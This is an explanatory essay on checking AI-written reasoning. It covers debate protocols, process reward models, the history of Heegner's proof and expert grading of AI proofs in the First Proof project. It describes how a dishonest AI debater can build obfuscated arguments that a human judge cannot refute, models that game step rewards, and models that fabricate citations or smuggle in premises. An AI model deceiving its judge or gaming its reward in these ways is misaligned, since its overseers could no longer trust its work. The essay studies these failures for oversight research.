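Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026), in *Solver Agent*, combine the two kinds of reading in a system for calculations in theoretical physics. A language model, the solver, writes each assumption, derivation and result as an entry in a permanent ledger and lists the earlier entries on which it depends. The solver must record its interpretation of the problem, its definitions and its conventions before deriving anything.

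One checker sees only a single entry and the entries that entry cites. Its instructions are to restate the claim, check whether the cited entries support it, and try to derive it independently or test it on special cases. For line 5, testing a = b would expose the error even if the solver had cited only line 4.

Another checker reads the whole ledger backward, from the answer to the problem. It looks for missing steps, unrecorded assumptions, and any use of entries that the solver has replaced, which stay in the ledger with a changed status. The system releases an answer only after this checker approves it.

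The solver must therefore declare what each step uses, and the whole-ledger checker must notice any omissions. Both are language models and may overlook the same thing. Morgensztern and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can scrutinise an assumption until someone has written it down. The solver also chooses which entries go to the single-entry checker, so a faulty step that it treats as routine gets only the final review.

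### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Anyone who reads the proof that 2 = 1 knows it contains a mistake and has only seven lines to search. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes much longer arguments in which the search fails. Barnes and Christiano had been testing debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. The debaters divide a large argument into parts, choose a disputed part, and repeat until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to settle. The researchers hoped that an honest debater could lead the judge to the flaw in any false argument.

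In an obfuscated argument, the conclusion is false and both debaters know it, but neither knows which step is wrong. For example, fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing any factor. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 22, from 23 to 44, from 45 to 66 or from 67 to 89. The reasoning is valid, since a composite number of this size must have a factor below 90. Only the last claim is false, because 83 is a factor. The opponent can find this error by trying every number, but if the number were a product of two enormous primes, the opponent would have to factor it to know which range to challenge.

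Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain why the absence of a known factor proves so little. They also give a general recipe in logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that nobody can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false, then makes two claims:

- A;
- A implies F.

Exactly one of the two claims, A and "A implies F", is false. If A is true, it cannot imply F, which is false, and if A is false, the first claim is false. To defend A, the debater picks another such statement, B, and claims that B implies A and that "B implies A" implies A. Together, these two claims imply A. The debater splits "A implies F" in the same way using a third statement, which leaves four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, still with only one false,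 and every inference that combines them is valid. A checker who accepts all the claims is right about 1,023 of them but must also accept F.

These arguments don't refute the third premise of the case for weak supervisors, that a solution is sound if every step passes, because one claim is false and a perfect checker would fail it. But it is hard to establish that every step deserves to pass. In the factoring example, each number takes one division to rule out, but there are far too many numbers to check them all. In the logical example there are only 1,024 claims, but they depend on statements that the debater chose because nobody could settle them. Questioning the debater wouldn't help, since the debater doesn't know where the flaw is either.

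An honest argument can look almost the same. It may have just as many steps, all necessary, and an opponent can say that one is probably wrong without being able to say which. Barnes and Christiano report that debaters could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. In some honest arguments on the same questions, the judge would have needed to be at least 99% sure of individual claims to reach the right verdict. According to a reply below the post, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the physics examples are less conclusive than the logical one.

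Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may only be able to trust arguments that are either short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to fail only when many steps are wrong.

### Estimating doubt instead of locating the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side can win without finding the flaw. A prover model answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims, and an estimator model gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, states whether the probability is too high or too low, and defends that subclaim in the next round. After the last round, a human judges a small claim. The prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it didn't.

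Take four ranges of possible factors, one of which contains a factor, and suppose that neither side knows which. The estimator says that each range has a 75% chance of being free of factors. The prover picks one and says that 75% is too low. In this simplified, one-round version,

- with probability 0.75 the range has no factor, and the prover gains 1 − 0.75 = 0.25;
- with probability 0.25 it has one, and the prover loses 0.75.

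The average gain is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. The average gain from saying "too high" is also 0. Under the older rules, the honest side had to name the faulty range and would have been wrong three times out of four.

The main theorem has two parts. An honest prover can secure a minimum average reward against any estimator if certain conditions hold. Against a dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward close to an amount proportional to how often its answers are right, and it needs only somewhat more computation than the prover. The theorem has these assumptions and limits:

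- *Provability.* An honest prover has to be able to answer correctly every subclaim that it raises.
- *Stability.* Small errors in the subclaims must not have a large effect on the conclusion.
- *Few subclaims per round.* The bound on the estimator's work includes the factor 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten.
- *Average performance.* The rewards favour right answers over many questions, but any single debate can come out wrong.

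Provability and stability are needed only to ensure that honest provers win. An estimator can defeat dishonest provers without them. However, the proof constructs this estimator using the true answers, so it shows that such an estimator exists but not that training will find one.

Stability is the assumption that matters most for step-by-step reasoning. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρε of changing. (The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who became co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.)

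Compare two claims that each rest on three true subclaims. If the first needs all three, one error is enough to overturn it, and the chance of that can be as high as 3ε. If the second needs only two of the three, overturning it takes two errors, and the chance is at most 1.5ε. So ρ is 3 for the first and 1.5 for the second. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Over six rounds, which divide a claim into 729 small ones, that factor is 3⁶ = 729 when every subclaim is necessary and 1.5⁶, or about 11, when two out of three are enough.

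The new rules therefore barely help with a proof in which every step has to hold, since a supervisor might as well read all 729 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that depend very precisely on each subclaim. If the only argument an honest prover can find is unstable, the estimator can win by expressing a little doubt about every step, and the protocol rejects a correct answer. They regard this as erring on the side of safety.

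In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a forum post about the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. That seems right for long proofs, because the original difficulty was telling a sound argument from an obfuscated one, and rules that reject both don't solve it. The protocol is more promising for claims with plenty of independent support, such as a conclusion that most studies of a drug agree on and that would hold even if a few of them were flawed.

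Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems might require machine-checked Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for fuzzier ones. Neither method would suit a long legal or medical argument in which every step is necessary, because the steps are hard to formalise and a single error can overturn the argument.

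## Correct steps rejected because they are unfamiliar

A strict checker guards against hidden errors, but it may also reject sound steps because they are unfamiliar. Take the earlier problem of two numbers, a and b, that add to 10 and multiply to 21. The usual way to find a² + b² starts by squaring a + b. Here is a less common solution.

1. The numbers average 5, so write them as a = 5 + t and b = 5 − t.
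2. Their product is 25 − t² = 21, so t² = 4.
3. The sum of their squares is (5 + t)² + (5 − t)² = 50 + 2t² = 58.

Every line is valid, but a checker could reject the first one for any of three reasons. If it compares the line with a known solution that starts from (a + b)² = 100, it will find nothing there about t. If it can't follow the step, it may not see why the same t serves for both numbers. Or it may demand more justification than it would for a familiar step, and ask for a proof that t exists, although it would let a solver square both sides of an equation without comment. (The proof is short. Let t = a − 5, and then b = 10 − a = 5 − t.)

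A developer who wants fewer of these rejections has to know which cause is at work. Taking away the known solution would stop the comparisons, but a checker that couldn't follow the step would be no better off. That checker needs an explanation of t, or more mathematics. (Some false rejections have nothing to do with unfamiliarity, such as those that follow from a checker's own mistakes in solving the problem.)

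Rollout labels can add to the problem. Xie and colleagues note that a correct step gets a low score when the completer makes a mistake afterwards. A completer trained on few examples that introduce t may well make a mistake after line 1, and a process reward model trained on such labels learns to reject the step.

### Learning from a few reference solutions

Balcan and colleagues, who defined the function h, also worked out how many examples it takes to learn a checker. In their set-up, one checker in a set H of candidates is perfect, but the learner doesn't know which. Problems arrive at random from a fixed source.

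In the simplest version, the learner receives random solutions with the first faulty step marked. A moderate number of examples is enough to learn a checker, but the guarantee covers only solutions from the same source. If the checker rejects step 4, a generator will change that step and try again until something passes, and the revised solutions may look nothing like the training examples. Balcan and colleagues therefore set a harder goal, which is that on most problems the checker must reject every faulty solution.

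They first assume that each problem has only a few correct solutions, and that an expert writes all of them down for the training problems. These reference solutions are the positive examples. To get negative examples, a program follows each reference solution and, at every point, labels as wrong every possible next step that leaves the references. (This requires the set of possible steps to be finite.) The learner then picks any candidate that makes no mistake on these examples. The number of training problems that it needs is at most

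(1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

where |H| is the number of candidates, ε is the share of problems on which the chosen checker may fail, and δ is the acceptable chance that learning goes wrong.

The proof starts with a candidate that fails on at least a share ε of problems. It passes one random training problem with probability at most 1 − ε, and all m with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that at least one of them passes all m problems is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

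With 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 99 problems. With a million candidates it needs about 168, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For infinite sets of candidates, a similar result holds with the VC dimension in place of the logarithm. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible pattern of YES and NO.

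The requirement is this low because the learner treats every departure from the references as an error. If the only reference for our problem squares the sum, the program labels "write them as 5 + t and 5 − t" as wrong, and the learner rules out any candidate that accepts it. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that such a checker can't verify legitimate solutions outside the references.

### Learning to accept most correct solutions

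Many problems have too many correct solutions to list. In the second version, the learner sees one random correct solution per problem and no wrong ones. The checker must still never accept a faulty solution, but it must also accept most of the correct ones.

Balcan and colleagues' method keeps every candidate that accepts all of the examples, and passes a new solution only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect checker always remains, so no wrong solution can pass. All of the method's mistakes are false rejections. To accept at least a share 1 − η of the correct solutions on most problems, it needs at most

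(|H| × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε)

examples. The number of candidates now appears directly, without a logarithm. The verdict depends on the whole set of candidates that remain, and 1,000 candidates can leave 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sets. The proof applies the earlier argument to sets instead of single candidates, and the logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is 1,000 × ln 2. With the same ε and δ as before and η = 0.1, about 70,000 examples are enough.

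That is an upper limit, and a learner with 1,000 candidates may need far fewer examples. But Balcan and colleagues also prove that in the worst case the number of examples must grow in proportion to |H|. Their construction resembles the 1,000 candidates in *Verify to Amplify*. With 1,000 candidates, it divides all possible solutions to one problem into 1,000 groups of equal size, and each candidate rejects a different group and accepts the rest. Only one group is wrong, and each correct example rules out at most one candidate. After 250 examples, a learner that accepts half of the correct solutions must accept some from at least 250 of the 750 or more groups it has not seen. The chance that the wrong group is among those it accepts from is at least a third.

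The cautious method accepts only solutions from groups that it has seen. In this worst case, its average performance is as follows.

| Correct solutions seen in training | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|
| 99 | 9% |
| 250 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,300 | 90% |

With the 99 examples that were enough in the first version, the checker would reject about nine out of ten correct solutions because they resemble none of those examples.

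Structure among the candidates can remove this difficulty. Suppose there are n rules of inference, and each candidate accepts exactly the solutions that use only the rules on its own list. There are 2ⁿ candidates, or 1,024 for ten rules, but the number of examples needed grows with n rather than 2ⁿ, because the learner only has to note which rules appear in correct solutions. The same holds whenever the set contains, for any two candidates, one that accepts exactly the solutions that both accept.

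In this example, the learner accepts an unfamiliar solution that combines known rules in a new order, but rejects one that uses a sound rule it has never seen. It will keep rejecting such solutions until the rule appears in a training example. A language model has no explicit list of rules, so it is unclear how closely its behaviour follows either case.

### When a step checker can write the solution

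In the first version of the theory, each problem has a single reference solution, and a checker accepts a step only if it continues that solution. Anyone with this checker can produce the solution by trying possible first steps until one passes, then possible second steps, and so on. A 20-step solution with 50 possible steps at each point takes at most 1,000 checks. Conversely, someone who can produce the reference solution can check any other solution by comparing the two.

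Checking and generating are therefore equivalent here, in that a fast method for one gives a fast method for the other. Balcan and colleagues find this surprising, since people usually believe that checking is easier. The two are equivalent because this checker judges validity and also steers the generator away from valid steps that lead nowhere or somewhere else.

The equivalence does not hold for a checker that judges only complete solutions. Suppose a logical formula is true for exactly one assignment of true and false to its variables, and each step sets one variable. Checking a finished assignment takes one pass through the formula. But no fast randomized method can find the correct assignment for every such formula, assuming that RP ≠ NP, a slightly stronger version of the conjecture that P and NP differ. As with the digits of a factor, this also rules out a fast checker that judges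 each setting as it is made.

The equivalence also fails when there are too many possible steps to try. If one step can set all 100 variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, and checking the step is again much easier than finding it. So a checker that accepts only the reference solution can be used to find that solution by trial and error when the steps are small, but not when each step sets many variables at once.

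### Heegner's proof

Mathematicians have rejected a correct proof because it was unfamiliar. The proof concerned unique factorization, whose failure undid Lamé's argument. The number 9 factors in two ways among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. If we replace 5 with another whole number d that no square greater than 1 divides, unique factorization sometimes holds. (For some d, the system also includes numbers in which a and b are both halves of odd numbers.) It holds for d = 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163, and Gauss conjectured that there were no others. Goldfeld's *Gauss' Class Number Problem for Imaginary Quadratic Fields* (1985) connects this with Euler's 1772 observation that x² − x + 41 is prime for every whole number x from 1 to 40. The number 163 is 4 × 41 − 1.

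By 1934, mathematicians had proved that the list was missing at most one number. In *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952), Kurt Heegner argued that the list was complete. Samuel Patterson's *The life of Kurt Heegner* describes him as a private scholar who never held a university appointment.

Heegner showed that each d with unique factorization leads to a solution of

y² = 2x(x³ + 1)

in whole numbers, such as x = 2 and y = 6. He could find all the solutions of this equation, and they led to no new d. But the route from d to the equation went through certain functions, and Heegner simply stated that two of them take whole-number values at the points that matter. In a 2011 review of *Diophantine analysis and modular forms*, Patterson writes that Heegner seems to have regarded such questions as routine, and that these functions were the main obstacle for readers.

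Bruno Schoeneberg, one of the original reviewers, reported in 1954 that he could not understand the proofs in several places. Heegner had built on Heinrich Weber's *Algebra*, a nineteenth-century work whose subject had since gone out of fashion. Birch (2004) recalls in *Heegner Points* that by 1952 nobody was left who knew the book well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done. He adds that Heegner wrote in an amateurish and rather mystical style, and that nobody tried very hard to understand him.

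Doubt about Heegner's proof became a belief that it was wrong. *The Gauss Class-Number Problems* (Stark, 2007) reports that mathematicians reaffirmed this belief at a conference in 1963. They commonly said that Heegner had relied on an unproved conjecture of Weber's. Stark calls this "absolutely false", since Heegner used the conjecture only in other parts of the paper.

Harold Stark published his own proof in 1967, and Alan Baker solved the problem by a different method at about the same time. Only then did experts return to Heegner's paper in earnest. Birch, who had heard that it was wrong, had to read Weber first, and by the end of 1967 he had decided that Heegner was right. Birch, Max Deuring and Stark each showed how to justify the disputed step without analysing Heegner's functions. Heegner had died in 1965. (*class number one*, an overview of the known proofs, calls Stark's proof equivalent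 to Heegner's. Stark disagrees, and invites anyone who thinks so to read both.)

Readers seem to have rejected Heegner's proof mainly because they couldn't follow it. They also demanded more of it than of a familiar argument, and Patterson thinks they had some reason to, because Weber and others had made mistakes in this difficult theory and Heegner was the first to use its full force on an open problem. Patterson also suspects that leading German mathematicians would have made more effort with a proof by an established colleague.

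A referee in 1952 could fairly have failed the disputed step in Heegner's proof if the step label meant "justified", but not if it meant "valid". People concluded that the proof was wrong because nobody could follow it, and a checker that can answer only YES or NO makes the same inference whenever it rejects a step it can't follow. A third answer, "not established", would have described the proof correctly and shown Heegner what to add.

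Heegner's vindication is weak evidence about whether Mochizuki's disputed proof of the abc conjecture is correct. Hardly anyone tried to follow Heegner's argument, whereas expert critics of Mochizuki spent a week going through his argument with him.

### Measuring the effect in models

A famous case shows that correct steps are sometimes rejected because they are unfamiliar, but not how often this happens. Overall rates of false rejection don't show how often either. In *AdvancedMathBench*, for example, GPT-5.5 rejected correct proofs because its standards were too strict. This is consistent with demanding extra justification for unfamiliar steps, but the results don't separate unusual proofs from usual ones.

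A direct test would give a checker two proofs of each theorem, one standard and one unusual, that experts had judged correct and equally detailed. If the checker accepted 90% of the standard proofs and 70% of the unusual ones, unfamiliarity would account for a gap of about 20 percentage points. Variations on the test could then identify the cause. If the gap disappeared when the experimenter removed a reference solution, the checker had been comparing each proof with that solution. If it disappeared when the writer explained the unusual step, the checker had either been unable to follow the step or required more justification for it than for a familiar one.

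Some tests treat unusual steps as errors by design. For one of its error types, *PRMBench* (2025) has a language model insert superfluous steps into a correct solution, so that "A, therefore B" becomes "A, therefore C, therefore B". A checker gets credit only for flagging C, even if C is true and follows from A. This makes sense for developers who want short solutions. But a checker that does well on such items has learned to reject valid steps, and a step that looks superfluous at first may be the start of a different method.

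Steps that backtrack are a separate problem. Suppose a generator writes "t² = 25 − 21 = 6. No, that is 4. So the answer is 50 + 8 = 58." The first statement is wrong, but the generator corrects it and the final argument is sound. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, developers usually train process reward models on labels that give only the position of the first error. These labels mark the slip but not the correction, so the model gets no examples of a good step that follows a bad one. If the developer then multiplies the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, the low score for the slip reduces the score of the whole solution even though the generator corrected it.

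*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these models also often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, partly because correct steps outnumber incorrect ones in the training data. A checker that judged steps by familiarity would accept incorrect steps that look normal and reject correct ones that look odd. Lowering its threshold for acceptance would make it reject fewer correct steps but accept more incorrect ones.

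### What the generator learns to avoid

When a developer uses the checker's scores to train a generator, a false rejection discards a good solution and makes the generator less likely to try that approach again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical step reward as the logarithm of the probability the checker assigns to the step being correct. A step that scores 0.99 gets a reward of about −0.01, and a step that scores 0.3 gets about −1.2.

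Suppose a problem can be solved by a usual method or an unusual one, each 20 steps long. The checker scores every step 0.99 except one correct but unfamiliar step in the unusual method, which it scores 0.3. If the reward for each step is the natural log of its score, the usual method totals about −0.2 and the unusual one about −1.4. The generator initially uses the unusual method in 5% of its attempts and the usual one in the rest. A common training objective is the total reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The optimum of this objective multiplies the original odds of using the unusual method by e^(D/β), where D is its total reward minus the usual method's, or about −1.2. With β = 0.5, the unusual method's share of attempts falls from 5% to about 0.5%.

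The obvious reply is to reward correct final answers too. This table shows the result of adding 2 to the reward for a correct answer. In the last column, the usual method's steps are valid but never reach an answer.

| What the developer rewards | Unusual method's share if both methods reach the right answer | Unusual method's share if only the unusual method does |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores only | 0.5% | 0.5% |
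| Step scores and final answer | 0.5% | 21% |
| Final answer only | 5% | 74% |

The final-answer reward helps on problems that only the unusual method can solve. Where both methods work, they earn the same bonus, so it doesn't offset the penalty for the unfamiliar step. That may not matter for those problems, but they are where the generator could most easily have learned the method. If it seldom uses the method on easy problems, it may not have learned it by the time a hard one requires it. The bonus also has no effect unless the generator uses the method at least occasionally.

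According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combining the two rewards is difficult to calibrate and may produce conflicting signals. In the example, the signals conflict in the last column, and calibration matters because a bonus of less than 1.2 would leave the usual method ahead even though it never solves the problem.

Some evidence suggests that step rewards make generators cautious. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes models that learned to collect step rewards by writing conservative analyses and short answers, which left less for the checker to mark wrong. These models often went through the given conditions thoroughly and then drew the wrong conclusion. The cases are selected, and they concern general caution more than avoidance of particular methods.

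Final-answer rewards are also unavailable for open problems and for many proofs, where an unusual step might be most valuable. Heegner's answer could be compared with Gauss's list of nine numbers, but most flawed proofs would have ended with the same list.

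## Human experts checking proofs written by machines

Expert readers rejected Heegner's proof even though it was correct. In 2026 mathematicians began to face proofs that machines write faster than anyone can read them. Confirming that such a proof is right, understanding why it works, and being able to find it unaided are three different achievements. For example, school algebra is enough to confirm each line of the solution that writes two numbers as 5 + t and 5 − t. Understanding it means seeing that the terms in t cancel because the two numbers lie equally far from their average. Thinking of t in the first place is probably the hardest of the three.

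A supervisor only has to confirm. But people often confirm a proof by understanding it, and sometimes by finding part of it again.

### How people read short proofs

*Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Annie and John Selden, 2003) reports a study in which eight undergraduates judged four student-written arguments for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Only one argument was a proof. On first reading, 46% of the students' judgements were right, which is no better than guessing. After the students reread the arguments and answered an interviewer's questions, 81% were right. Many of the early mistakes therefore came from how the students read, though the questions may also have helped.

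One of the faulty arguments proved the converse, that n² is a multiple of 3 whenever n is. The converse is easy to prove (if n = 3k, then n² = 3 × 3k²), and a reader can check every line of such a proof without noticing that it proves the wrong theorem.

For *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Keith Weber observed eight mathematicians as they checked arguments. When they doubted a step, they sometimes wrote a rigorous proof of it, sometimes settled for an informal argument, and sometimes tried a few examples. Writing the proof means producing the step, so part of their checking required the competence to produce it. Trying examples takes much less competence, but it can only make a true step look plausible. The mathematicians also read an argument differently depending on whether a student or a colleague had written it.

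In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which suggests they were working out the unstated reason why one line follows from another. The mathematicians still sometimes disagreed about whether a short argument was valid.

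A larger study the next year measured that disagreement. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) showed 109 research mathematicians an argument from undergraduate calculus. It goes roughly like this. For every k except −1,

∫ xᵏ dx = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) + c

As k approaches −1, the fraction approaches ln x. For x = 2 and k = −0.99, it is 0.696, and ln 2 is 0.693. So the integral of 1/x is ln x + c. The conclusion is true, but the last step needs a reason why the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit.

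About 27% of the mathematicians called the argument valid, and the rest called it invalid. Those who accepted it usually kept their verdict after reading an objection from other mathematicians. They could presumably follow the objection, so the disagreement seems to be about how much a proof may leave out.

None of this tests the harder case. The proofs were short, and most of the mathematicians could probably have proved the theorems themselves.

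### First Proof and the failures behind confident answers

In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems questions from their own research whose answers the mathematicians have found but not published. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced the first ten questions in February, limits the test to the last stage of research, when the question and the framework are already settled.

The organisers tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the systems produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten questions, and expert reviewers judged two of the proofs correct.

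OpenAI also ran an unreleased model, with some human help. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on experts' feedback, at least six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February, *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) listed only five as likely to be correct. The company was no longer confident in its proof for question 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Capable, sympathetic readers had missed the error at first, and readers outside the company found it.

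The question-setters also described what had gone wrong in the systems' answers. From these accounts, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, distinguish four kinds of failure:

- *citation fabrication*, where the model cites a lemma or paper that does not exist;
- *premise smuggling*, where it asserts a substantial claim as if it were common knowledge;
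- *silent reformulation*, where it solves an easier problem than the one set;
- *a compatibility gap*, where it carries out each local step correctly but never shows that the pieces fit together.

A checker who judges only individual steps can miss the last two. Question 8 concerned a surface with corners. The model proved that the surface could be smoothed near each corner, but not that the smoothed patches would agree where they overlapped, so the proof had a gap even though no line was wrong. Silent reformulation resembles the proof of the converse that the Seldens gave their students, but a reader needs research-level knowledge to notice the reformulation.

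Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then had a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write eight proofs for three of the questions. All eight were wrong and each contained a smuggled premise, but none contained a confirmed fabricated citation. In one, the model called a false claim "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and reasoned correctly from it to a false conclusion. A program that searched for phrases such as "standard argument", and had another model judge each one, caught smuggled premises in four proofs. In the other four, the model had applied a real theorem or formula where its conditions were not met, and used no such phrase. Eight proofs are too few to say how common this is in stronger models.

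### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

Mathematicians discussed First Proof's first batch informally on a message board. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some of the answers were nearly impossible to check. The organisers therefore hired referees for the next round.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day meeting of 30 specialists at Harvard in June. Four AI systems had written 39 solutions, each at most 12 pages long, to ten new problems. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Any revisions to the mathematics had to be repairs that a mathematician in the field could make without anyone checking the result.

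The editors rated five solutions essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three. They rejected the other 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed.

The people who set the problems recorded how long their own proofs had taken.

| Problem | Time the human solvers needed | Machine solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (topology) | a few hours | 4 of 4 |
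| 1 (computability) | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4 (geometry) | about two weeks, part-time | 0 of 4 |
| 5 (random processes) | four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6 (lattices) | four to five months | 2 of 3 |

The referees finished all the problems in two days, so checking took much less human time than finding, at least for the harder problems. This is good evidence that people can confirm a proof without the effort of finding it, but not that they can do so with less competence. The problem-setters had suggested referees who knew the field, and one of them said that an expert in the right literature could have solved problem 1 in a few hours. The reports also compare the machines' proofs with the human ones, so the referees apparently had a correct proof to refer to.

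Checking the machine's proofs took longer than producing them. Thirty experts graded for two days, which is 60 working days in total, or about a day and a half per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took about 39 minutes and $12 per problem. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the grading "a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, which adds that reviewing a proof normally takes half a year or more.

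### Rejecting a step that nobody could prove

The referee reports show how experts reject steps that they have not worked out for themselves. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes. One submission began with two inequalities. A referee didn't need to know how to solve the problem to reject both, because it was enough to imagine the boxes enlarged. Multiplying every side by c multiplies the left of each inequality by c⁴ and the right by c⁵. Doubling the boxes therefore doubles the right side relative to the left, and halving them halves it, so neither inequality can hold at every size.

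Knowing the literature could serve the same purpose. On problem 3, a submission cited published work for a lemma that nobody had published. The referees could reject the step because they recognized that even a slightly weaker version of the lemma would be a form of an open conjecture, probably at least as hard as the one behind the problem.

In a submission on problem 8, the model presented a crucial claim as a known fact, with two citations. The referees found that one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. After spending a long time on the claim, they agreed that it was probably true but that proving it would take substantial work. They rejected the submission without being able to prove or refute the claim, like Liouville with Lamé's step.

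Other errors took more precise knowledge to find. One proof for problem 5 needed a property to hold at every starting point, but the theorem it cited guarantees the property only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions of total weight zero. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have found this error hard to isolate. The submission described the property as the key point, so a reader could have known where to look and still accepted the step because they didn't know the difference between "everywhere" and "almost everywhere".

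Experts also accepted a correct proof that used an unfamiliar approach. Another submission on problem 5 proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution did, and used one of the same tools differently. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. Heegner's proof was not received as well, but these referees were working in an active field and were paid to read the submission closely.

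The difference between confirming a proof and understanding it was clearest on problem 6. The referees agreed that two solutions were correct, but learned less from them than from a good human proof. One referee said the first was hard to check line by line because its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated, and another said the second had "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

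Referees did not always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the second batch to build a test for automatic checkers. It left out one system's solutions and any others on which the referees disagreed, which reduced about 30 solutions to 16. Some of the disagreements may have been over minor points, such as whether a correct proof was flawless or needed better citations.

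In the third batch, in October, wrong solutions could receive negative marks, while a blank one scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this marking accounts for the burden of reading a wrong proof, and warns against pooling the results with those of the second batch, because the problems and the marking both changed. According to First Proof (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, and ProofCouncil, an academic system built on Astra, solved nine. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions still received negative average marks for exposition. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and solved three, as *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports. Declining a problem helps a supervisor a good deal, because nobody has to read a wrong proof to find out that it is wrong.

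### A counterexample that still needed a proof

A square grid of n points with spacing 1 has about 2n pairs of points that are exactly 1 apart, and carefully scaled grids have somewhat more. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of such pairs among n points in the plane grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every fixed δ above 0. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture.

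Specialists had to read an argument to check this counterexample, because the conjecture concerns how fast the number of unit distances can grow with the number of points. Counting the pairs in any particular set of points, however large, could never refute it. The disproof had to establish that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) unit distances. Other counterexamples are easy for anyone to check, such as a factor of 8051 given to refute the claim that 8051 is prime.

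The Washington Post, which has a content partnership with OpenAI, quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon calling the disproof a "spectacular solution". Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, wrote that AI was helping mathematicians to explore their subject more fully. Praise is less informative than a referee's report, but such people probably wouldn't offer it if they doubted the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof has already inspired further work. If so, other mathematicians understand enough of it to build on it.

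Erdős had raised his prize for the problem to $500 in 1995, and nobody had claimed it. People who could confirm the disproof had therefore failed to find it themselves for decades. The disproof is the best example here of experts accepting reasoning they had not been able to produce, though a famous problem gets far more attention from readers than most machine-written proofs will.

### When good writing stops being evidence

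Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things, so a reader could often spot a bad proof before finding the error. He says AI "has broken that signal" because its arguments look convincing whether or not they are right. Weber's mathematicians adjusted their reading to the author, but a machine's fluent writing gives them little basis for doing so.

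Machine-written proofs may still contain some warning signs. Referees in First Proof's second batch noticed that the AI systems explained routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones. This can warn a specialist, but only because they know which steps are hard. Someone with less knowledge could easily assume from the careful routine passages that the whole proof was careful.

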